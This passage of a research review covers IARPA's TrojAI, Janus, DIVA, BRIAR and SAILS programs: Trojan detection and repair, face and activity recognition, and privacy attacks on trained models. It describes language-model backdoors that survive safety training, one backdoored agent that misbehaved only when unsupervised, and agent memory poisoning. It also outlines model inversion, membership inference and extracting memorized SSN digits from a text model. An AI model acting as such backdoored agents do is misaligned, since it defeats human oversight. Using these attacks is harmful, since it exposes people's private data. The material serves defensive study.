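Neither method works best in every case. Weight analysis did well when the models in a round were similar, but fell behind in the second object detection round, which mixed more data sets and designs. Detectors built for one image round tended to do worse on another, although one team's later versions transferred better between rounds. NIST tried combining detectors from several teams in two rounds, and both times the combination beat any one team's detectors.

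Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 in the language-model round, but this result needs the most caution because the test set had only 12 models. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If six of the models had Trojans, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly once in 924 tries on average. However, 12 models can't represent the variety of Trojans an attacker might use. The winning method, from Purdue, looked for the Trojan's response instead of its trigger. It tried each word piece in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty, as it would if it had memorized a fixed sentence.

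A follow-up by the Software Engineering Institute confirmed this worry. Trojans in the round had to work more than 95 percent of the time. When the institute ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable Trojans, the worst fell to roughly chance. Detectors held up better in an earlier question-answering round. Most lost less than 0.05, even though the weaker Trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the testers' scale of success, where 1 is perfect.

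Unreliable Trojans are still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trigger that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

### False alarms when Trojans are rare

About half the models in the program's tests had Trojans, but the share is probably tiny among the models that people download. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI detectors had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems when tried on models from public collections.

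When Trojaned models are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with the cyberattack forecasts that Dixon discussed. A test set that is half Trojaned doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a test set of 1,000 models, half of them Trojaned, it raises 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are right. If instead one model in 1,000 has a Trojan and somebody scans 100,000, the detector catches 95 of the 100 Trojaned models but also flags 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are then right, although its ROC-AUC is the same in both cases.

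For even half of its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,000. Confirming a rate that low with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The largest TrojAI test set had 504 models, clean and Trojaned together. Trigger inversion has an advantage here because it produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can test before discarding the model.

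### Natural Trojans

Some false alarms point to real faults. A model trained on pictures of cows in fields may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and one trained on aerial photographs may learn to identify schools by their playing fields. Nobody planted these shortcuts, but an enemy could use them, such as by building a soccer field at a military base. Reese and colleagues call them natural Trojans.

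Natural weaknesses were a persistent problem in the tests. In most of the first ten rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory then studied how closely natural weaknesses resemble planted ones. Using the traffic-sign models of September 2022, they searched for small patches that would make each model misread a sign. In Trojaned models, the search often found the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80 percent of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

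A detector can't reliably identify a planted trigger by checking whether it works nearly every time, because the detector rarely reconstructs the trigger exactly. In object detection, the Purdue team's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time, and patches found in clean models could also work more than 50 percent of the time. The team had to use the model's confidence as well to tell them apart. The distinction may matter less to a buyer than it did for the scoring, since a model that a sticker can fool is a risk whether or not someone planted the weakness.

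### Removing a Trojan

A large model is expensive to replace, so the program's second phase, which began in 2022, also covered repair. The testers measured it with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 95 to 19 percent, the first part of the fidelity score is 0.8. If the model's accuracy on normal inputs drops from 90 to 81 percent, the second part is 0.9, and the fidelity is the product of the two, 0.72. A team therefore can't score well by removing the backdoor if the repair also ruins the model's accuracy on normal inputs. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

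Teams tried several ways to repair models. One method retrains the model on randomly labeled data until it loses both the Trojan and the ability to do its original task, then retrains it for that task on a small set of clean examples. Another, distillation, trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, the program manager, called distillation "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers.

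On image classifiers, the best method had a fidelity above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. It left the Trojan in place and corrected the model's internal signals each time the model ran. Its designers had trained it on 288 similar models.

Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce had a fidelity of 0.52, and after its repairs the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to about 41 percent, but its models then scored 25 percent on MMLU, the same as guessing on four-option questions. Even a good score would not prove that a model has no backdoor, because the testers measured only the triggers they had planted. A buyer doesn't know which triggers were planted, and Reese and colleagues conclude that no existing method can guarantee complete removal.

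### Are large language models beyond inspection?

In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), Reese said that detection was harder in larger models but that the teams were proving it was "not an unsolvable problem". Two years later, the final report's summary called large language models a "security crisis" and described traditional detection methods as "obsolete" for them.

The perfect scores of April 2024 came from an easier problem than the one in the summary's warning. Those Trojans produced a fixed piece of text in response to a fixed phrase, which is the kind of response the winning method searched for. The warning concerns triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A Trojan might also make a model write insecure code, worded differently each time, leaving no fixed sentence to find. Trying inputs one by one is infeasible because a vocabulary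 of 30,000 word pieces allows about 2 × 10²² sequences of just five pieces. "Obsolete" is still stronger than the program's own results support, since its detectors did find the simpler Trojans in models with billions of weights.

The research that Reese and colleagues review mostly supports their pessimism. Work from 2024 showed that poisoning 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data could have effects that survived later safety training. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of the same year, standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against attacks sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior better. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark last updated in 2025, found that backdoors work in several families of language models and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them.

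Another 2025 attack targets AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks. It plants harmful records in an agent's long-term memory through ordinary conversation. Neither of TrojAI's methods would find this attack, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Newer defenses therefore check a model while it is working. Chain-of-Scrutiny, described in a 2025 paper, has the model set out its reasoning and then checks whether that reasoning supports the answer, since a trigger tends to make a model jump straight to the attacker's response. PeerGuard, also from 2025, has several agents check each other's reasoning in the same way. Neither method requires guessing the trigger, and Chain-of-Scrutiny also works for customers who can use a model but can't see its weights. But the check has to be running when the trigger arrives, and an attacker can plan for monitoring.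 In a 2024 demonstration, a backdoored agent looked for signs of human supervision and misbehaved only when it found none.

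## What did the face and video programs achieve, and what privacy risk did they raise?

Janus and DIVA tried to automate work that people do by eye. Janus software looked for one person among many photographs, and DIVA software looked for a few important seconds in hours of video. IARPA reported that both programs produced software that outperformed what it was compared with. The software had to be trained on pictures of people, and in April 2019 Dixon asked how to stop someone from extracting such pictures from a trained model.

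### How software compares faces

Face recognition software turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and compares the lists. Patel, Castillo and Chellappa (2016) describe a multi-stage system that does this, which they tested on Janus data. It finds the faces in an image, links pictures of the same person across video frames, and aligns each face so that features such as the eyes are in standard positions. A neural network, trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people, then produces the numbers.

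One common way to compare two lists, a and b, is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Two arrows that point the same way get a score of 1, and two at right angles get a score of 0. The system treats two pictures as showing the same person if their score is above a chosen threshold.

This works best on passport photographs, where the rules fix the pose, lighting and expression, so most of the difference between two pictures comes from the people in them. In a street photograph, a turned head or a strong shadow can change the image more than replacing the person would. IARPA's *Janus* lists four such problems: aging, pose, illumination and expression. Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers*, thought that people and software might never be able to identify a face that is mostly covered or that fills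 only a few pixels.

Many older systems used only the best frame from a video. IARPA wanted the Janus teams to use every available picture, and a simple way to do that is to average the lists. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and a picture from the left gives (1, 0) while one from the right gives (0.6, 0.8). A new picture from the front gives (0.89, 0.45). Its similarity to each old picture is about 0.89, but its similarity to their average is almost exactly 1. Averaging cancels out some of what was peculiar to each view. However, one picture of the wrong person in the set will shift the average toward that person's list.

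### How accurate was Janus?

Testers describe a face recognition system by two rates:

true accept rate = same-person comparisons accepted / all same-person comparisons

false accept rate = different-person comparisons accepted / all different-person comparisons

Lowering the match threshold raises both the true accept rate and the false match rate. According to IARPA's *Our Programs*, Janus reached a true accept rate of 85 percent with one false match in 100,000 comparisons. IARPA adds that the algorithms were twice as accurate as the most widely used government software, but does not explain how it measured that.

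An error rate of one in 100,000 still produces many false matches when a system searches a large gallery, or collection of known faces. An analyst who compares a stranger's picture with 10 million faces should expect a list of about 100 false matches. If the stranger is in the gallery, there is an 85 percent chance that the right match is also on the list. If not, every match is wrong, and the analyst cannot tell from the list which case applies. Software can sort the matches by score to save time, but the top one may still be a lookalike.

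The program also produced the kind of common test data that Dixon later said buyers needed. Existing face benchmarks had become too easy, partly because researchers had collected the pictures with ordinary face detection software. Any face the software missed, perhaps because it was in profile, was left out of the test. For the first Janus benchmark, IJB-A, Klare and colleagues had the faces marked by hand. The set covers 500 people in every pose and tests both finding faces and recognizing them.

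Five hundred people turned out to be too few to measure rare false matches precisely. Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues (2017) explain in *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* that the set offered relatively few comparisons between different people. Noblis (2017), a company that worked on the benchmarks, makes the same point about very low false accept rates in its slides. Five hundred people form 124,750 different pairs. If a system makes one false match in 100,000 comparisons and the testers compare each pair once, they should expect about one false match. They could notice a system ten times worse, which would produce about 12, but they could not reliably tell a good system from one twice as good. IJB-B and its successor, IJB-C, were meant to allow finer measurements.

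### Finding activities in security video

IARPA said that when DIVA began, software could already rival people at detecting objects in images, but not at detecting activities. Somebody carrying a heavy box to a van, loading it and driving away may look ordinary in any single frame, because the activity can be recognized only from the order of events.

A typical detector therefore works in stages. It first draws a box around every person and vehicle in each frame. It then links the boxes over time by position and appearance, so that it recognizes a woman near the gate as the same person from one frame to the next. Next it picks out stretches of video that might contain an activity, such as those where a person's path meets a vehicle's. A trained model labels each stretch with an activity and a confidence score. Mistakes in one stage affect the later ones. If the software loses the woman behind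 a pillar and treats her as a new person when she reappears, it may never connect the box she picked up with the van she loaded.

Models trained on home videos and films work poorly on security footage. A person filming usually points the camera at the action, but in security footage the action is rare, often at the edge of the picture and sometimes split between cameras. DIVA's researchers labeled activities in an existing collection of outdoor video and also recorded new video. One DIVA data set, MEVA, is open to outside researchers.

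AIwire (2018) reported that IARPA chose six teams for DIVA, with NIST and the software company Kitware as evaluators. NIST's tests, known as ActEV, weigh missed activities against false alarms. DIVA's final goal was to detect 75 percent of activities while raising a false alarm 2 percent of the time. In May 2022, SIGNAL reported that the program had nearly reached that goal.

This performance is more useful for searching old footage than for live monitoring. An investigator with 24 hours of footage from one camera would have to watch only about 29 minutes of false alarms, or 2 percent of the day, plus the real events the system detected. That is a great help if missing a quarter of the events is acceptable. For live monitoring, IARPA wanted one operator to watch a whole network of cameras, but at 2 percent, 50 cameras would produce enough false alarms to fill the operator's shift. If the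 limit applies separately to each type of activity, an operator watching for ten types would reach that point with five cameras.

IARPA also reports that DIVA's detectors found more than twice as many activities as a human control group. The control group was made up of crowdsourced workers, and trained guards who know the site might do better. The comparison also leaves out how many false alarms the detectors and the workers raised.

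### Recognizing people from 300 meters

IARPA next sought to recognize faces from further away. In September 2019, two months after Dixon left, it asked companies and researchers what they could offer for such a program, as Biometric Update's *IARPA seeks information on long-range biometric recognition and identification technologies* describes. This led to BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). According to Nextgov's *Intel Agencies Seek to Perfect Biometric Recognition from Drones* (2020), IARPA created the program because face recognition still depended heavily on lighting and camera position, which nobody can control at long range.

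BRIAR adds body shape and gait to face recognition. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) lists the conditions as distances of 300 meters or more, air turbulence that distorts the image, and views from watchtowers or drones at a downward angle of at least 20 degrees. The program started in November 2021 and was planned to last 48 months. By June 2025 its main research teams were Michigan State University and Systems & Technology Research, a company that had also worked on Janus and DIVA.

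Combining face and walk recognition can greatly reduce false matches, but it can also reject the right person more often. Suppose a face check at a distance wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000 and a walk check wrongly matches one in 10. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, requiring both to match cuts false matches to one in 10,000. But if the face check accepts the right person 90 percent of the time and the walk check 80 percent, the two together accept the right person only 72 percent of the time. BRIAR's systems are supposed to merge the evidence instead of requiring both checks to pass, so that a very clear face can make up for an unclear walk.

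### Surveillance, unequal errors and consent

Critics of government face and video analysis object first to surveillance itself. IARPA has justified its programs on public safety grounds. When it launched DIVA, it described a tool that could quickly locate an attack or spot threats outside government buildings and in busy public transportation areas, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches DIVA program*. It lists counterterrorism, border security and the protection of troops and infrastructure as uses for BRIAR.

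These are serious purposes, but the software is not limited to them. A system that can find a bomber in a crowd can also find a protester. Until recently, governments could use only as much video as they could pay people to watch, and DIVA set out to remove that limit. DIVA's detectors label what people do, not who they are, which makes them less intrusive on their own, but an agency could still pair them with face recognition. The agencies that adopt IARPA's research, and whoever oversees them, are responsible for setting limits on its use.

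Another objection is that errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others, which a single average can hide. Suppose a tenth of all comparisons involve a group whose members the software falsely matches ten times as often as everyone else. A system with an overall rate of one false match in 100,000 would then have a rate of about one in 19,000 for that group. IARPA's summary of Janus gives only the overall rate. The researchers did try to vary their test data, and IJB-A includes people from a wider range of places than earlier benchmarks. This makes a test more likely to include the faces a system handles badly, but testers still have to report results for each group separately to show a gap.

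Consent is harder to reconcile with the research. Klare and colleagues argued that closing the gap between software and people would take large labeled collections of realistic pictures, meaning pictures that weren't taken for a face recognition test. Asking everyone in them for permission would be slow and would probably make the collection less varied. Removing a face from a public data set is also difficult, because other people have copies. Dixon's question was about a less obvious kind of copy, which a model may store in its weights.

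### Can somebody recreate the training faces?

Federal News Network reported that at the April 2019 conference, Dixon asked how to ensure that nobody could "take the algorithm that you created and go back and recreate the faces". Researchers had already done something close to this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Warning Signs* (2019) shows a face reconstructed from a recognition model and describes a separate attack that used a drug-dosing model to predict patients' genetic markers.

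The technique, model inversion, resembles the trigger search in TrojAI in that the attacker changes the input, not the model. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), in *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a model that recognizes ten people. The attacker knows that one of them is called Philip but not what he looks like. The attack starts with an image that the model scores equally for all ten people, so Philip's score is 0.10. The attacker keeps making small changes that raise the score to 0.30, then 0.60, then 0.85, by which point the image may resemble Philip.

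The result is a typical picture of Philip rather than a particular photograph, and it may be blurry. An attacker may do better with the internal signals that one layer of the network produced for a photograph, because a similar search can look for an image that would produce the same signals. In systems like those in Janus, the list of numbers that represents a face is a set of such signals, so deleting the photographs and keeping only the lists may protect people less than an agency expects. The people in the lists may not be the ones whose pictures trained the model, so the agency has to protect both groups.

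Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether the training data included a given picture or person. It works because models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. Kegelmeyer and colleagues explain that the attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data and trains a substitute model on it. The substitute might give its top three answers scores of 0.69, 0.15 and 0.11 for an example from its training data, and 0.42, 0.30 and 0.21 for a new one. The attacker then trains a second model to distinguish the two patterns and applies it to the target model's scores.

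Early membership inference attacks needed several substitute models, data similar to the target model's training data, and knowledge of the target's design. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *ML-Leaks* that attackers could succeed with less. Such attacks can expose sensitive information. For example, if an agency trained a model only on pictures of suspected smugglers, anyone who learned that a person's picture was in the training data would also learn that the agency suspected that person.

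Text models can leak training data more directly. An attacker can give the model the words "My SSN is" (SSN stands for US Social Security number) and see which digit is most likely to come next. In the example from Kegelmeyer and colleagues, that digit is 3, with a probability of 0.36. The attacker adds the 3 to the prompt, runs the model again and gets a 5. If the model has memorized a real number, repeating these steps can recover it digit by digit.

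A dishonest programmer could even write training software that encodes private records as digits and hides them in the last decimal places of the model's numbers, for example by changing 0.323750 to 0.329833. Changes that small may hardly affect the model's answers, but anyone who knows the encoding can recover the records. Kegelmeyer and colleagues called the available remedies for all these attacks "a distressingly shallow set of ideas". IARPA's name appears on the second page of their June 2019 slides, and their employer, Sandia National Laboratories, was one of TrojAI's testers.

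### What happened to SAILS?

In its draft for SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), IARPA sought models that resist both model inversion and membership inference, Intelligence Community News reported. The defenses had to work against attackers who could only query a model and against those who knew everything about it. Teams could change the model's training, design or handling of inputs and outputs, but had to keep it accurate and fast. According to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI*, the program would cover face, voice and text models and run for 24 months, in four six-month rounds.

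IARPA planned to score the defenses using published attacks. This allows a fair comparison between teams, but a defense that stops every published attack may fail against a new one. MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers Day Session for Two AI Related Programs* quotes a larger goal, to establish "a science of security for privacy vulnerabilities", which would presumably have required explaining why a defense works.

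Reports of Dixon's April 2019 remarks are hard to reconcile with IARPA's earlier announcements. Federal News Network did not name the program that would protect training faces and wrote that a draft announcement was coming later that year. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) repeated this. But IARPA had already published the SAILS draft on 11 December 2018, and Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019) shows that the agency had invited bidders to a meeting about it in February.

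Dixon was almost certainly talking about SAILS. She described it alongside TrojAI, its partner at that meeting, and said both programs would last about two years, which fits the SAILS plan. The word "draft" was most likely a mistake, since it appears in the reporter's summary and not in a quotation from Dixon. The final announcement was still to come. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2018) had given early 2019 as its expected date, so by April it was probably late. IARPA might instead have been preparing a second draft, but there is no other sign of one.

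IARPA had planned to start SAILS in November 2019, four months after Dixon left, but there is no public sign that it ever issued the final announcement. No list of research teams or results is known either. For TrojAI, IARPA published a final announcement and has since named the teams and released the results. It may have dropped SAILS, moved the work elsewhere or continued it without publicity.

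### Defenses from other researchers

Work on the problem went on without SAILS. One well-developed defense is differential privacy, which the Penn ASSET Center's *Privacy Attacks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models* recommends after its researchers attacked real census data and image models. It limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one example, then for any set S of possible models:

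P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a photograph was in the data can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent by examining the model. Engineers provide this protection by capping how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

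Faces are harder to protect because a data set often has many pictures of each person. If the guarantee covers single photographs and somebody appears in 50 of them, the effective ε for that person can be as high as 5. The attacker's estimate could then rise to more than 99 percent, which leaves hardly any protection. Engineers can instead apply the limit to all of a person's photographs together, but this reduces accuracy further. The limit also conflicts with the purpose of a model like the one that recognizes Philip, which has to learn what he looks like. A model that only learns to compare faces in general can retain less about any one person.

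Protection that works on average can also leave a few people exposed, often those whose pictures are unusual. *MIST* (2023) describes a defense for these cases that trains a model to behave as it would have if any given example had been missing. In tests, it made known membership attacks much less effective. It covers attackers who can only query the model, which is half of SAILS's goal, and it was not designed to stop anyone from recreating a face. Research on measuring such leaks still receives public funding. NSF's *Privacy Auditing Frameworks and Defenses for Machine Learning Models* records a grant to Pennsylvania State University, running until June 2030, for work on models trained on tables of data.
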